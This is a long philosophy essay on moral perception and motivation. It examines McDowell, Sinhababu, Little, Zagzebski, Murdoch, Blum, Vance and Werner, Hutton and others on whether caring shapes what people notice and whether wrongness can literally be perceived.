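Sinhababu agrees with McDowell that people often don't weigh a consideration at all, but he explains this silencing differently. Suppose he has to give an exam on the evening of a fun party. He could leave his students without an exam paper, but he knows he is too responsible to do that, so he thinks of the party wistfully and never weighs going. He would feel much the same about a party on another continent that he couldn't reach in time. In his view, we don't weigh what we know we won't get, whether distance or our own character prevents it.

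On this account, immoral desires can silence moral reasons too. Sinhababu used to eat sausages without weighing the suffering that eating meat causes animals, though he knew about it and thought it bad. Long-time smokers may be just as resigned when someone reminds them of the dangers. Sinhababu concludes that moral reasons have no special silencing power.

This explanation fits the shopkeeper who lets his business close rather than cheat. He knows he won't falsify the accounts, so he can grieve for the shop without considering fraud. But Sinhababu has explained only why people leave a consideration out of their deliberation. The smoker's health is still an excellent reason for her to put the cigarette out, however little she thinks about it. McDowell meant that the danger is no reason at all for the courageous soldier to leave, and that the soldier is right not to count it. Sinhababu's account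 doesn't imply this, which critics of silencing may see as an advantage.

Sinhababu's explanation also requires people to know in advance what they will do. A soldier under fire for the first time may have no idea whether he will stay at the bridge, so Sinhababu should expect him to weigh the danger. A veteran who has stayed many times might not weigh it. That seems plausible, but it makes silencing a product of experience, so a brave recruit could still weigh the danger.

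### Can one state both describe and move?

Gareth, who is waiting at the bus stop opposite, also sees the man with the broken leg, but he feels nothing and does nothing. A Humean can say that he believes everything Ines believes about the man but lacks her desire. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire he already has, so argument alone could not give Gareth hers. McDowell's defenders answer that Ines is in a single state, a besire, which both represents the man's need and moves her to help, and that Gareth isn't in that state.

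Humeans have argued that besires are impossible, because beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, introduce the idea with an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it ought to match the world, while a desire is like the list because it aims to make the world match it.

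Michael Smith turned this into an argument for the Humean view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He argues that anyone with a motive for acting has a goal, that having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and that such a state is a desire. To show why a belief couldn't also be such a state, he explains direction of fit without the metaphor. When a person sees that something isn't so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to persist and to make her act. Smith calls a single state that tended both to disappear and to persist in this way "plain incoherent".

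The objection doesn't apply to a besire with two contents, which Little (1997) proposes in *Virtue as knowledge*. If Ines believes that the man's injury calls for help and wants him to get it, seeing that nobody is helping him is no evidence against her belief, so the state persists and moves her to act. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, makes a similar point about the belief that adultery is wrong. A person would give up this belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false, but while she has it, it disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong.

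Little's answer shows that besires needn't be incoherent, but people may still not have any. In 1994 Smith argued that the idea that people have them is implausible. If believing that one ought to help and being moved to help were one state, nobody could lose the motive and keep the belief. Yet depression, he says, can leave someone's "evaluative outlook intact" while removing their motivation altogether. Bromwich objects that Smith assumes this without arguing for it. We ordinarily observe only that depressed people go on saying what they ought to do. She cites studies in which depressed people thought irrationally and took an unduly bleak view of themselves, their surroundings and their future.

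Those studies show that depression affects thinking, but having a bleak view of one's future is very different from failing to grasp that a man with a broken leg needs an ambulance. Many depressed people also blame themselves bitterly for letting others down, which suggests that they still believe they should have helped, but someone who blames herself isn't wholly unmoved. Neither side can settle the matter by citing depression without first deciding what counts as still having the belief.

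Besires also look as if they were invented just for morality, since most beliefs don't seem to move anyone. Bromwich replies that every belief disposes a person to act, think and expect things accordingly, so moral beliefs are not unusual in this. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive him. Later she says she hadn't realised that any marine turtles were dying out. It is hard to see in what sense she believes that the flatback is endangered.

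A Humean can accept what she says about Margot. How people act on a belief depends on what they want. Ines and a thief may both believe that the man can't walk and act on that belief, Ines by calling an ambulance and the thief by taking his time stealing the man's wallet. The belief that one ought to help may be different, but the two sides disagree about whether someone can have that belief and feel no inclination to help.

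### What the directions of fit are

Sobel and Copp attack Smith's description of direction of fit. They use two cases, the first to show that beliefs can easily survive a contrary appearance. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The second shows that some desires disappear when the facts go against them. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning. She really does want them to win, but she loses that desire when she sees them losing.

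The natural repair is to say that a belief gives way only to an appearance that the person trusts. Sobel and Copp reply that to trust an appearance is to believe that things are as they appear. Smith would then be using the notion of belief to explain what a belief is. This would be a serious problem for a definition of belief and desire, which they take Smith to be offering, but it would not stop ordinary people from telling the two apart.

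Iain Law (2007) draws a different lesson in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. He thinks that beliefs and desires are subject to different standards. We ought to drop a belief when the evidence is against it, whereas the desires we ought to have depend on prudence and morality. Because these are different kinds of "ought", one can favor keeping a state while the other favors dropping it, without contradiction, even if the state has only one content. Law imagines that someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and that you manage to believe it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it.

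So Law doesn't need Little's two contents to block the argument. But the pixie example is less helpful as a model of Ines, because someone who believes in pixies for money doesn't thereby want there to be pixies. If we give Ines a besire with one content, the obvious content is that the man is getting help. She would then have to believe that he is getting help while wanting him to get it because he isn't. Moral and prudential reasons for keeping such a state wouldn't make it a sensible response to what she sees. On Little's version, she has a true belief about his need and a desire to meet it, which is much closer to what a kind person is like.

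Law and Little both remove a reason for thinking that besires are impossible, but neither gives us a reason to think that Ines has one. A positive case might start from the other woman in the street. *Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit* (2013) defends besires by considering appetites, without relying on the intuition that moral judgements move people. If hunger is a single state that presents strawberries as worth eating and makes someone want them, then Sinhababu could be right that kindness is like hunger, and McDowell could still be right that kindness doesn't divide into a belief and a separate desire.

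If moral beliefs are besires, Gareth doesn't really believe that the man's injury calls for help, though he may say so. If Smith is right, Gareth may believe it as firmly as Ines does. The difference is hard to detect, because both sides can agree that he saw the leg, knows that it hurts, and could tell a policeman that somebody ought to have called an ambulance.

### Pity worn thin

Linda Zagzebski tries to accommodate both sides in *Emotion and Moral Judgment* (2003), which argues that a judgement such as "he is pitiful" begins as both a thought and a feeling, and that people then learn to make it without the feeling.

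She explains the combination by comparing "nauseating" with "rude". If the smell of fried onions makes Gareth feel sick, it is nauseating to him, and he can't be wrong about that. But he can take offence at a remark that isn't rude, so "rude" describes something about the remark. Someone who had no idea what it is to take offence wouldn't fully understand "rude", though, which makes it different from "square".

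Zagzebski argues that "rude" doesn't just mean "disrespectful, and apt to cause offence". Our offence is directed at the rude remark, unlike nausea caused by onions. She thinks that no purely factual description captures how the remark strikes someone who feels that way, so seeing it as rude is a state whose thought and feeling can't exist apart. She treats pity in the same way. To see someone as pitiful is to feel pity for him, and because pity inclines people to relieve suffering, the judgement that expresses it already has some power to move them.

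She calls such a judgement "ground level", and says that people learn words like "pitiful" by making these judgements face to face. But they also need to talk about pitiful people they have only heard about, or who lived long ago, or who never existed. So they learn to judge *that* someone is pitiful without seeing him *as* pitiful, which is the first step in what she calls thinning. She compares this to a driver recognising a red stop sign by its shape, without sensing red. At the next step the person stops using the word "pitiful" too, and thinks only "I should do something to help him". By now the person's attention has moved from the man to what she ought to do.

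A faint copy of the original pity usually remains in these thinner judgements, so we are a little surprised when people don't act on them. Depression or weariness can remove it completely. Zagzebski thinks that philosophers who deny that moral judgements move people have been misled by looking only at the thinnest ones, about what is right or what one should do.

Thinning explains depression better than Little's besires do. On Zagzebski's account, a depressed nurse still truly judges that her patient is in a pitiful state, and she understands that judgement because she remembers, however dimly, what pity was like. Zagzebski therefore doesn't have to say that the nurse has stopped believing it.

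Zagzebski also objects to McDowell that if a salient fact is simply one that stands out vividly, it is unclear why it should move anyone, because a thought that doesn't motivate won't start to do so merely by becoming more intense. If the virtuous person instead "appreciates" the fact by feeling its force, she and everyone else seem to have the same thought but respond to it differently, which is the Humean view. Zagzebski proposes that the perception is itself an emotion.

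Zagzebski's use of "seeing as", like McDowell's use of "salient", makes part of her claim true by definition. She reserves the phrase "see as pitiful" for people who feel pity, so Gareth can't see the man that way. Her further claim, that the thought in pity can't exist without the feeling, isn't true by definition. Humeans usually test such claims by trying to imagine one without the other. Zagzebski says she can't do this with pity, but she admits that the test may not prove much, since few people have a clear idea of what makes up such a state.

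Her account is in any case more compatible with the Humean view than it sounds. She says that awareness of the plain facts, together with a person's emotional dispositions, causes the emotion. So Ines must already be aware that the man is hurt before she can pity him. Her pity may change how she sees his injury, but she doesn't need it to notice the injury, so Gareth can notice it too.

Gareth's understanding then depends on his past. Suppose he worked on ambulances for twenty years and no longer feels anything. On Zagzebski's view, he can still judge that the man is in a pitiful state and know what he is saying. But if he has never pitied anyone, he can't understand the judgement at all. She suggests that an amoral person of this kind might learn the appropriate use of words such as "right" and "should", though one may doubt that he really understands them.

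On this version of the concept claim, past feeling is enough for understanding. Zagzebski supports it mainly by a comparison with colour, but the comparison may fail. Sighted people usually tell that something is red by having the sensation of red. If Ines feels pity only after she is aware of the facts, a man who had never felt pity could be aware of the same facts, and might learn which of them people find pitiful. He would miss what pity is like, and perhaps part of what "pitiful" means, but he might still pick out the right person.

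### Noticing without caring about him

A Humean who says that Gareth *could* see everything Ines sees needn't expect him to. If desire directs attention as Sinhababu thinks, someone with no wish to relieve suffering will often miss it. Sinhababu makes the same point about honesty. Honest people notice when they are about to lie, while truly dishonest people may not care enough to notice. So the Humean view both supports and explains the attention claim. Ines might never have learned what she knows about the man without her concern, but that concern isn't part of what she knows.

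Other desires can lead people to notice some of the same facts. A thief may spot the broken leg sooner than Ines does, because the man can't chase him. A lawyer looking for injury claims will notice the leg, the skid marks and the names of two witnesses. But suppose the man keeps saying he has to fetch his daughter from school. Ines will ask which school. The lawyer hears him too, but has no use for the information and may forget it within a minute. His interest leads him to notice what matters only when it happens to help a claim. If what matters varies as much as McDowell and Sinhababu both think, no interest of this kind is likely to lead someone to notice it in every case.

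One interest might lead someone to notice the same things as Ines. Vera, the outsider who recorded which acts the villagers called cruel, wanted to know how they would judge each new case. She could stand on the pavement and try to work out what a kind person would find important here. She would then have a motive for attending to everything Ines attends to, including the daughter. The Humean view allows this. Vera would need curiosity, or some other desire to get the answer right, but she wouldn't need to care about the man.

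McDowell says that when a lioness defends her cubs, we call her brave only by courtesy, because she acts from instinct. Sinhababu thinks instead that animals with the right desires are virtuous, and that maternal love may be the oldest virtue. The lioness presumably notices a threat to her cubs because she wants them safe. If that counts as virtue, a creature can have it without being able to recognise a moral requirement as one. Someone who thinks that virtue involves getting hard cases right will say that she has only part of it.

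The way desire directs attention also gives a reason to doubt that concern is enough. If Ines is moved more by suffering that is vivid to her, she will tend to go to whoever is making the most noise. Suppose the car also hit a cyclist, who is lying silent behind a parked van. First-aid courses often teach people to check quiet casualties first, since someone who can shout is at least breathing. Ines would go to the cyclist if she knew this, and her concern would give her a reason to learn it, but the man's moans would still draw her toward him. A first-aider who felt nothing for either of them might reach the cyclist sooner.

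## A tired passenger: how caring directs attention

Ines had a man's moaning to draw her attention, but most needs are quieter. The American philosopher Lawrence Blum's best-known example is about one of these. In *Moral perception and particularity*, Blum (1994) describes John and Joan, who are sitting on a subway train. All the seats are taken and some passengers are standing, though the carriage isn't uncomfortably full. One standing passenger is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but isn't paying her any particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable.

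Blum thinks John and Joan differ morally even before either has offered a seat or decided not to. A person may have excellent principles, apply them impartially and deliberate well, but this may not help her if she doesn't recognise that her situation is a moral one. John may have the same principles as Joan, and he might stand up at once if she pointed the woman out to him. The notices that ask passengers to give up their seats to elderly, disabled or pregnant people wouldn't have helped him, because the woman doesn't appear to be any of these.

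We can't infer much about John's character from one journey, though. He may be on his way home from a night shift, and Joan may have noticed the bags because her own arms still ached from yesterday's shopping. Blum's point applies to John only if he regularly misses this sort of thing. Even then, the difference between him and Joan could be kindness or a habit of watching people.

### Looking again

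Joan seems to notice the woman without trying. Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher whom Blum credits with drawing attention to moral perception, was more interested in people who have to work at it. In her example, a woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, undignified, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves impeccably towards her. In time she begins to suspect her own judgement and admits to herself that she is conventional, perhaps narrow-minded and, in a phrase that Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* quotes, "certainly jealous". So she looks again, and gradually comes to find the young woman refreshingly simple, spontaneous, gay and delightfully youthful. Murdoch lets us suppose that the daughter-in-law has gone away or died, so that only the older woman's view of her can have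 changed.

Murdoch calls this effort "attention", a word she borrows from the French philosopher Simone Weil and explains as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". According to the study *Iris Murdoch*, she identified goodness with the ability to see things, and above all people, undistorted by fear, expectation or wish. Murdoch thinks the mother-in-law achieved something by having second thoughts, although someone who judged only her conduct would find nothing in them to praise, since she had behaved correctly all along.

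The example also reverses the order that the attention claim would lead us to expect, in which we care about someone first and notice her good qualities as a result. The mother-in-law starts out disliking the young woman and makes herself look, and any affection comes later. Something else must have made her look, perhaps a sense of fairness, embarrassment at her own jealousy, or love for her son. So a person can come to see someone accurately without first caring about *her*, as long as she cares about something that gives her a reason to look.

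The mother-in-law may still not see her daughter-in-law accurately. *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience*, a paper on Murdoch, raises the question of whether there is any fact about whether the daughter-in-law is juvenile or refreshingly simple. The mother-in-law has good reason to distrust her first opinion, because jealousy could have produced it whatever the young woman was like. But her second opinion could also be wrong, because she presumably wants peaceful Christmases with her son, and this wish could make his wife seem delightful whatever she was like. She can check some of her judgments. If she thought the young woman vulgar, she probably expected her to boast about money or be rude to waiters, and she may realise that this has never happened. The change from "noisy" to "gay" is harder to check, because she has heard the same laughter all along and only interprets it differently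 now.

### Little's two claims

Murdoch writes as though justice, love and accuracy went together, and Margaret Little distinguished two ways in which they might. The attention claim, from *Seeing and Caring* (Little 1995), is that caring about people and moral ends plays "a pivotal though contingent role" in making someone reliably aware of morally salient details. The concept claim is that a person must have various emotions and motives to understand moral concepts autonomously.

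Little is arguing against an old view of good judgement. Beck (2023) explains in *Attending to the Full Moral Landscape* that Enlightenment thinkers in particular saw emotion and desire as contaminants that make people sentimental and partial, so the ideal judge would be detached. Little complains that people who hold this view tend to assume, without argument, that reason and feeling are separate.

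The attention claim is plausible because morally important details are often small, vary from case to case, and are things nobody has asked about. Someone who cares about a person is likely to notice them without searching, just as a gardener who loves her roses sees the first curled leaf while looking for her keys. But Little calls the connection contingent, which allows that something other than caring might direct attention in the same way. For example, a gardener who only wants to win a prize for her roses will also see the leaf.

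The claim that caring directs attention doesn't explain what is wrong with a detached judge who misses nothing. Little imagines an ideal knower who has all the social, psychological and physical facts, but from whose point of view "all is seen but nothing is cared for". She thinks he would still lack moral knowledge. Two people can both see that torture is painful, but the one who also sees it as evil recognizes its painfulness as a reason not to torture. For Little, becoming aware of a situation's moral features means coming to see certain facts as reasons for some response, and anyone who sees a fact as a reason has a motive to act on it. The detached knower has no such motive, so although he sees that torture is painful, he doesn't see that it is evil.

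An externalist will reject the last step. On that view, the detached knower can accept that pain is a reason not to torture, and even explain well why it is, without being at all inclined to stop a torturer. Beck notes that Little assumes internalism here. Without that assumption, her example shows only that someone can see the pain without seeing the evil, not that caring is what enables a person to see the evil.

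A more promising test of the concept claim is to ask what "autonomous" understanding involves. Someone who understands cruelty for himself can presumably apply the word to new cases without asking anyone, and can tell when others have misapplied it. Vera, the outsider who studied how villagers use the word, did some of this when she predicted their verdict on the eve of the wedding and noticed that they minded chained horses but not chained dogs. What did she still lack?

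### What Mary doesn't know

The most famous counterpart of Little's speaker who has never seen green is Mary, a colour scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, whose article about her Little cites. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Mary lives in a future in which scientists have discovered every physical fact. She has learned them all from lectures on a black-and-white television, in a room where she has never seen a colour. Jackson thought that she learns something when she leaves the room and first sees colours, and concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts.

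This supports Little up to a point. Someone who had studied cruelty thoroughly but never minded anyone's suffering would presumably learn something when he first did. But even before Mary leaves the room, she could use a suitable instrument to pick out red things, such as ripe tomatoes, and in bad light she would do better than most of us. Similarly, Vera may be able to tell which acts are cruel without knowing what it is like to mind cruelty.

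A defender of the concept claim can reply that Mary's instrument is useful only because people with colour vision have settled which things count as red. McDowell thinks values resemble colours in this respect. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, describe him as holding that both are real but depend on human responses. If he is right, Vera depends on people who mind cruelty, just as Mary depends on people who see red. But Vera could still be a competent judge without minding cruelty herself, as long as other people mind it.

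The comparison with colour works less well where people disagree. Nearly everyone agrees about which tomatoes are red, so Mary can calibrate her instrument on almost anybody. Vera has to decide whose reactions to trust. Pointing out that the villagers are inconsistent doesn't help her much, because they could become consistent either by bringing the dogs indoors or by no longer minding about the horses. Someone who feels for the dogs is strongly inclined to bring them indoors. Vera could appeal to a principle, such as that equal suffering matters equally, but she would have to get that principle from someone, and villagers who prefer to stop minding about the horses can reject it.

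So the concept claim is more plausible about people who want to correct a community's use of a moral word than about people who only want to follow it. Even then, a feeling for the dogs doesn't prove that chaining them is cruel, since one of them may be a husky that sleeps happily in the snow.

Beck applies Little's view to nature, which is a useful test of how much a feeling can reveal. A hiker on a coastal mountain overhears a group discussing plans to log the slopes and build on them. She feels angry and has a deep sense that the development would be wrong. Beck argues that such feelings reveal the moral standing of the forest and the mountain. He points out that the companies that extract resources have all the relevant scientific information about what they are destroying.

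But people care in much the same way about things that nobody thinks they can wrong. A man may be distressed to see his late uncle's car scrapped. His distress shows how much the car means to him, but not that scrapping it wrongs the car. Forests may have moral standing, but showing that they do would take an argument that distinguishes them from cars. Little says that people need certain emotions to understand moral concepts, but it doesn't follow that everything they feel those emotions about has a moral claim on them.

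### Where people look

Vance and Werner think that philosophers like McDowell can explain what a virtuous person sees without claiming that anyone literally perceives kindness or cruelty. They propose a more modest view, which they call attentional moral perception. On this view, perceptual attention tends to go to moral "difference-makers", the features of a scene that make a moral difference in that situation, and a shift in attention can change what a person judges and decides. A difference-maker needn't be a moral property. A person's wince can be one, and so can the redness of a traffic light when a driver has just hit a pedestrian, although in most situations redness makes no moral difference.

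On this account, Joan's eyes go to the woman's fingers under the handles of the bags, or to the way she keeps shifting her feet. Vance and Werner say that attention of this kind explains how virtuous people notice what others overlook, how they recognise that a situation calls for moral thought, and why they make fewer mistakes about things like whether someone is suffering. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts all this and adds evidence for the point about mistakes. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people describe a target on a screen more accurately when an arrow has already drawn their attention to the right place. John would probably be as good as Joan at judging whether the woman was uncomfortable if he looked at her properly.

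The experiments that Vance and Werner cite are of uneven value for the question of caring. In one, Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is about the shortest time in which a person can consciously see them. People identified moral words such as "justice" and "victim" faster and more often than other words of similar length and frequency. In another, Anderson and colleagues showed people neutral faces with captions such as "threw a chair at his classmate". Later they showed one of these faces to one eye and a house to the other, so that the viewer was aware of only one image at a time. The faces with bad reputations stayed in awareness longer. Vance and Werner take both results to show that attention favours what is morally relevant. But words such as "justice" and "victim" are also related in meaning, so reading one may make it easier to read the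 next. And viewers may have attended to the faces with bad reputations out of self-protection rather than moral concern.

Teoh and colleagues asked people to accept or reject ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, where rejecting an offer left each of them with fifty dollars. When people had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own amount or their partner's. When they had ten seconds, it made no difference. In some trials the experimenters chose at random which amount a person had to look at first, and this still affected how generous they were. So directing people's attention could change their generosity without making them care any more or less, at least for hurried choices between sums on a screen.

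Rahal and colleagues assigned people to two groups, the Giants and the Titans, and tracked their eyes while they shared money. Everyone paid less attention to members of the other group. People who were generally more self-interested also put less effort into finding out about a decision when it concerned an outsider, while more altruistic people made less of a distinction. Of all these experiments, this one bears most directly on the attention claim. Its support is modest, because belonging to a group with a made-up name affected where even the more altruistic people looked.

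### Tolstoy at the guillotine

Hutton thinks that something would still be missing even if John's attention went wherever Joan's does. One difficulty is that much of what matters can't be directly observed. If a politician makes an innocent-sounding remark with a coded racist meaning, even an attentive listener needs to know some history to see what is wrong with it. Ruth, too, had to remember that her neighbour had just come out of hospital.

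Hutton's main objection is about the step from non-moral facts to moral conclusions. John can learn by paying attention that the woman is tired and that he isn't. But apart from a few trivial cases, no set of such facts seems to entail that he ought to do anything. If he already believes that people who can stand easily should give up their seats to those who can't, he can apply that belief to what he sees. Attention alone doesn't explain where such a belief came from, or how an experience could lead someone to abandon it.

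Hutton uses Leo Tolstoy as an example of someone who gives up a moral belief. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that society was progressing and that capital punishment was sometimes justified as a means to progress. Then he watched an execution in Paris. He saw the head come away from the body and heard it thump into the box, and he understood, as he later wrote, that no theory of progress could justify what he had seen. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads, so if the execution had only drawn his attention to facts like this, he should have gone on applying his theory to them. Hutton thinks that Tolstoy's horror presented the execution to him as wrong, and that this gave him a reason to change his mind.

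Hutton therefore describes virtuous people as those who tend to feel emotions that fit the moral status of what they encounter. They owe this to their upbringing, and a bad upbringing can teach people to feel revulsion at harmless things. He also thinks emotions explain the patterns of attention that Vance and Werner describe. An emotion keeps a person's attention on its object and changes as she learns more about it. Someone who is starting to feel insulted may notice a wry smile and realise the apparent insult was a friendly joke.

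But emotions can change people's minds in either direction. A juror who has always opposed the death penalty may see photographs of a murdered child and conclude that the killer should hang. His horror may be as strong as Tolstoy's, and like Tolstoy's it presents something as wrong. Hutton answers that people can form reliable beliefs from somewhat unreliable emotions if they watch for reasons to distrust them. This is sensible, but it means that a feeling such as the juror's has to be checked against something other than itself. It also allows that someone without the emotion could change his mind in other ways, for instance by finding that his theory of progress would justify executing people he knows to be innocent.

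Hutton's account of attention has another difficulty, which he mentions in a note. An emotion can't direct attention to something the person hasn't already registered, so he supposes that people monitor their surroundings for important things before they attend to them. Joan must have registered something about the woman before she felt anything for her. Hutton is probably right that emotions usually train this monitoring where other people's welfare is concerned. Love seems to explain why a mother may sleep through a passing lorry and wake at a murmur from the cot. But a night porter who hates his job and has no fondness for the guests also learns to wake when the bell rings.

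### When caring misleads

Caring can help people notice things, but it can also mislead them. Quigley (2015) argues in *Caring and the Apprehension of Value* that we come to see other people as mattering largely through caring about them emotionally, which roughly means having feelings that match how well things are going for them, for their sake. He thinks that, all else being equal, we should consider skilled carers' moral intuitions more reliable than other people's, but he accepts that many biases affect caring. In one of his examples, Jamir is angry with a customer who left no tip for Jamir's son, a waiter. Quigley describes how the anger keeps drawing Jamir's attention back to the offence. In that state, Jamir probably won't ask whether the customer had waited an hour for his soup.

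Quigley's remedy is for Jamir to consider the incident as someone attached to neither side who cares about the interests of both. He calls this unaffiliated caring. He doesn't want people to take this view all the time, because he thinks close relationships give us reasons to devote ourselves to friends and family. Jamir isn't wrong to care more about his son, but it makes him a poor judge of the customer.

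*Care, Concern, and Advocacy* (2015) argues, against the ideal of the detached investigator, that caring about how an inquiry turns out can also make people better at it. Love for a child with a rare disease may lead parents to search harder than their family doctor and find research the doctor hasn't had time to read. But they may also weigh the evidence less evenly than the doctor would, and put far too much faith in a small trial with encouraging results.

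Concern can even make people look away. In an eye-tracking study that Vance and Werner cite, people had to decide whom to sacrifice in an imaginary emergency. They then generally avoided looking at the person they had sacrificed, possibly to reduce the conflict between their guilt and their approval of the choice. Similarly, a man who loves his dying friend may keep putting off his visit to the hospice because he can't bear to see her like that. He therefore doesn't learn that she wants someone to telephone her sister, although a volunteer who hardly knows her learns this by visiting every Thursday.

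Self-interest has a similar effect. Hochman and colleagues showed people two patches of dots and told them always to choose the patch with more. In some trials they paid for correct answers, and in others for choosing a particular side, whether or not it was right. When people had a reason to cheat, they looked less at the part of the screen where they could have seen the correct answer. Vance and Werner observe that looking in this way makes it easier to do wrong and hides the evidence from the wrongdoer. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example had to overcome something like this when she looked again.

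Mole (2024), in *Emancipatory Attention*, thinks that Murdoch's kind of attention suits personal relationships better than large-scale injustice. In a relationship, generalisations can hide what a particular person needs, but when an injustice affects a whole society, attending closely to each person can keep us from noticing the pattern. For instance, a head teacher may agonise over every decision to exclude a pupil. She meets the parents and takes the child's troubles seriously, and each exclusion seems justified. A clerk who cares about none of the pupils could still find, by adding up the year's figures, that most of those excluded are Black, though few pupils at the school are.

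The head teacher will be even less likely to spot the pattern if she prides herself on not noticing race. *Attention and Blindness* (2002) criticises people who think this blindness makes their view of others more just. It argues that we can hardly understand what we owe someone if we ignore the system of oppression that affects her.

But the clerk's figures may not be enough to change the head teacher's mind. According to *Knowing How to Feel* (2021), emotional numbness can help a system of ignorance survive the evidence against it, and responsible inquiry requires people to engage emotionally with experiences that the dominant view leaves out. On this account, the head teacher might read the figures, feel nothing and file them. Mole warns, though, that privileged people may develop a taste for hearing about others' suffering without doing anything about its causes. A head teacher who wept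 over the figures and then filed them would not help her pupils either.

### Could a duty do the job?

If caring so often misdirects people, perhaps they need something steadier to guide their attention. Immanuel Kant described a man whose own sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy for others, but who still helps people in need because it is his duty. Kant was interested in the moral worth of the man's action, but the man must first notice that someone needs help. Kant says that other people's troubles don't touch him because he has enough to do with his own, and someone in that state could easily walk past a broken lift, as Ruth's neighbour Colin did. He would need a duty to look for people in need as well as a duty to help them.

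Colin could make it a rule to knock on the woman's door whenever he goes to the shops, and on that Tuesday the rule would have worked as well as Ruth's concern. But if the woman grips the door frame while saying she doesn't need anything, Colin can leave, having followed his rule. He can add an item about door frames afterwards, but next week the sign that she needs help will be something else, perhaps a pile of unopened post.

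The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman has a better model than a checklist. She thinks that people acquire "rules of moral salience" as they grow up. These rules alert them to the features of a situation that need moral thought, before they begin to reason about what to do. Critics object that no manageable set of rules could cover every feature that might matter, but a rule needn't list them. Colin's rule could be to find out how the woman is really getting on, which would give him a reason to pay attention to the door frame, the post and anything else that might show this.

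If Colin followed this rule well for a year, he would be much like someone who cares about her. He would have a lasting disposition to look out for her welfare and would lack only the feeling. The feeling might still make a practical difference, because Ruth doesn't have to remember to be concerned, whereas Colin could forget his rule or decide he had done enough for one week. A phone reminder might make up for this. So his case doesn't threaten the attention claim, but it does show why Little was right to call the role of caring contingent.

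Training can more fully replace caring when people know what to look for. *Attention and Blindness* stresses that perceptual abilities aren't fixed and that improving them is hard moral work, but some of this work doesn't need a moral motive. Drowning swimmers are often silent and hardly splash. A bored lifeguard on the last day of the season may recognise the signs while the swimmer's mother, looking straight at him, thinks he is playing. She loves her son but has never learned what drowning looks like. The lifeguard's employer has told him when to watch, whom to watch and which signs to look for. Nobody has given him such instructions for the train home, where he may sit for four stops without noticing that the woman opposite him is struggling with two heavy shopping bags.

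## A burning cat: can wrongness be perceived?

Noticing that a woman on a train is struggling with her bags takes some alertness, but other cases seem to take none. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines that you round a corner and see a group of young hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You don't have to work anything out, he says, because "you can see that it is wrong".

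People use "see" loosely, though. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, points out that we also claim to see that one statement doesn't follow from another, and that a physicist may say she sees a proton when she sees only a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber. Both sides agree that an ordinary passer-by would know at once that the hoodlums were doing wrong. They disagree about whether the wrongness appears in what she sees or only in what she thinks about it.

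The literal view is called contentful moral perception. Preston Werner, who defends it, describes it in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* (2023) as the view that we can perceive moral properties "in the same sense as tables, tigers, and tomatoes". The content of an experience is how it presents things. When you look at a tomato, your experience presents something round and red, and it is accurate if something round and red is there. On this view, your experience of the burning cat can also present the act as wrong. This requires much more than the attentional moral perception that Vance and Werner describe, which requires only that your attention goes to what matters, such as the cat's distress.

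If the view is true, we can take McDowell's talk of perception literally and ask what a person needs in order to see wrongness, just as we can for colours.

### Two people watching

The main argument for the view comes from the philosophy of perception. Susanna Siegel describes a woman who learns to recognise pines, much as the newcomer learned to pick out Queen Anne's lace. The pines begin to stand out to her, though the same light reaches her eyes as before. Siegel argues that the best explanation of the change is that the woman's visual experience now presents the trees as pines. If so, experience can present more than colours and shapes.

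Werner applied this method to morality in *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2014). Clean before-and-after cases are hard to find because few adults can remember a time when cruelty didn't bother them, so he compared two people instead. As Reiland describes the case in *On Experiencing Moral Properties* (2021), Norma, an ordinary adult, and Pathos both see the hoodlums set the cat on fire. Pathos understands other people's states of mind perfectly well but can't feel empathy. Werner drew on psychological research about people he calls "emotionally empathetic dysfunctional individuals". Norma and Pathos see and hear the same things, but the scene surely feels different to Norma. Werner thinks the best explanation is that her experience presents the act as bad and Pathos's doesn't.

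Werner considers other explanations of the contrast. Norma judges that the act is wrong, but Pathos could judge the same from a rule he had learned, and the scene would still feel different to him. Norma wants the cat's suffering to end, but someone could have trained Pathos to want that too. And Norma might not want anyone to intervene if she knew the burning was preventing a greater disaster. Werner concludes that neither a belief nor a desire accounts for the contrast.

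Reiland replies that Werner has overlooked the obvious explanation, which is that Norma feels empathy, Pathos doesn't, and empathy has a feel of its own. In Väyrynen's comparison, a woman alone in a dark forest hears strange noises and feels afraid. Without the fear, her experience as a whole would be very different, but the fear isn't something she hears. Norma's horror may similarly belong to her experience as a whole without adding anything to what she sees.

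This is hard to answer because Werner's example stipulates that empathy is the difference between the two observers. The contrast also leaves open whether Pathos perceives the badness. His eyes and ears work as well as Norma's, so he might perceive it and simply fail to respond, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A Humean would readily accept that description.

### What would wrongness look like?

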